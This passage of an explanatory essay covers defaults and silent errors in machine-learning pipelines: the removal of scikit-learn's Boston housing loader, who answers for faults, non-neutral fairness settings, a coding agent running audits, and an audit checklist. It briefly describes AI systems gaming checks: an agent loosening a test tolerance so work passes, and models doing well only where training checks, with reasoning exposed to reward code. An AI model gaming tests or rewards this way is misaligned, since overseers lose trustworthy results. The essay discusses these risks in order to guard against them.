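The practical case against removal, as Grisel pointed out on the scikit-learn mailing list, was that a lot of code used the function and that removing it would break tutorials and books that were slow to update. But the same is true of any deprecation, and people who wanted the data could still download it with one line of code from OpenML, a public repository.

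Scikit-learn's maintainers deprecated the function for loading the Boston housing dataset in version 1.0 and removed it in version 1.2. The function's documentation, *sklearn.datasets.load_boston*, said that the dataset had "an ethical problem", discouraged using it except to teach about ethics, and gave code for downloading it for that purpose. Since the removal, anyone who runs an old tutorial that calls the function gets an error message with the same explanation.

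This repair was sensible because it reached people just before they used the data and left them a way to study the problem. It was an unusually easy case, since a teaching dataset has good substitutes and no bank or hospital depended on it. Hiding the function would have kept the tutorials working, but their readers would have continued using the data without learning what was wrong with it.

### Maintainers or users

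The case for holding maintainers responsible is strong because a change they make reaches every user, and they know the setting exists, while a user may have hundreds of settings to think about. But maintainers can't foresee every use of their library, and only a lender can measure error rates among its own applicants.

Faults start in several places, which supports sharing the work of testing and repair. Of 88 silent errors that Jiang and colleagues studied, 32% came from users' code, 32% from frameworks, and the rest from places such as hardware and compilers. The users' true share may be higher, because 70 of the 88 cases came from reports filed with software projects, where people mostly report problems with the software itself. Wen and colleagues found 27 of their 61 problems in packages that the training frameworks depended on, so a framework's maintainers may ship a fault that somebody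 else has to fix.

Black and colleagues wrote in 2023 that US discrimination law puts the burden on the company that uses the model. If the model has a discriminatory effect and evidence shows that a less discriminatory one performs equally well, the company may have to switch. The company can't rebut that evidence by saying it used the library's default setting. A lender that has never tried another setting also can't know whether a better model was available.

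Maintainers can reasonably be expected to document each default, say what they tested it on and announce changes, while whoever deploys the model tests it on the people it will affect. Inside a company, each boundary needs a named owner. Redwood Research estimates that Anthropic would have needed a couple of person-weeks to set up a process for catching reward code that exposes reasoning, which is little work compared with training a leading model.

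### Whether any default is neutral

Some people argue that no default is neutral, so maintainers can't escape responsibility by choosing the ordinary value. They are right about settings that determine whose errors count. The two lending configurations from the first section both have a 10% error rate if the bank averages over people. If the bank instead averages each group separately and then averages the two results, a person in group B counts four times as much as a person in group A, because group B is a quarter of the size. The first configuration still scores 10%, but the second scores 17.5%. Each rule treats either people or groups equally, and no third rule avoids the choice. Maintainers can't avoid it by leaving the setting blank either, because users will copy somebody else's value.

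The argument doesn't apply to bugs. Swapping the rows and columns of a weight matrix is an error, and a developer can fix it without taking a position on fairness. Schelter and Stoyanovich make a similar distinction. People disagree about whether to correct for bias that comes from society, but if a pipeline itself introduces bias, its developers should measure it and find the cause. Team members who disagree about what is fair can start with these problems, since they can at least agree that a join shouldn't accidentally drop older patients.

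Even if no default is neutral, some can be better than others. A maintainer can prefer a default that someone has tested on several groups to one that nobody has tested.

### When an AI agent chooses the settings

A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs, operates Plumbline at Amazon. It chooses which configurations to test, runs the jobs and proposes causes for any failures. The rules for passing are fixed within each version of the system, so the agent can't make a test pass by loosening a tolerance without fixing anything. A second agent reconstructs each finding from the raw records, and a person approves the plan and confirms every problem. Wen and colleagues say they are moving toward full automation, and they want the agent to propose and test new checks.

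Their results show that an agent can run such checks usefully, but they don't measure how well agents choose libraries and settings when building a pipeline from scratch. An agent that learned to program from public code will probably favor whatever is common in that code, including values that nobody thought about. Redwood Research worries, based on judgment rather than experiment, that current AI systems mainly try to do well in ways that their training might check, and so seem likely to overlook errors like exposed reasoning.

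A team can run a counterfactual test on its own agent by giving it the same task 20 times, changing irrelevant details such as the project's name, and recording the libraries and settings it uses each time. If the choice of loss function changes with the project's name, the agent had no good reason for it. If the agent keeps the same default all 20 times and never mentions it, the setting belongs on the inventory as one that nobody chose. The team can also require the agent to list every default it keeps that could affect a group of people, with a reason for each.

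### An audit checklist

The sample sizes below are starting points, and rarer faults need more.

| Check | Passes if |
|---|---|
| Print every setting after the software has loaded | Each one has a recorded origin and a named owner |
| Read 100 random records at each boundary, and at least one from every data source and training task | The reader knows what should be absent and doesn't find it |
| Put a made-up word in the reasoning and search the grader's input | The word isn't there |
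| Alter only the reasoning in 400 episodes and rescore them | The average reward moves no more than in unchanged reruns |
| Replace one example in a batch | The outputs for the other examples stay the same, apart from rounding |
| Run one batch through two independent implementations | Token IDs match exactly, and losses and gradients match within measured noise |
| Save, reload and export the model without training it further | The weights are identical |
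| Count each group before and after every step | No single loss, and no total loss, is unexplained |
| Retrain small models with one suspect setting changed | No group's results worsen by more than the variation between seeds |
| Test the exact file, chat template and serving software that users will get | Results by group and refusal rates match those of the original model |
| Rerun the tests after every library upgrade | Any changed default has a recorded decision |
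| Add a test for each fault found | It fails on the old code and passes on the new |

If a check can't finish, for example because there is no independent implementation to compare with, the auditor should record it as inconclusive, never as a pass.
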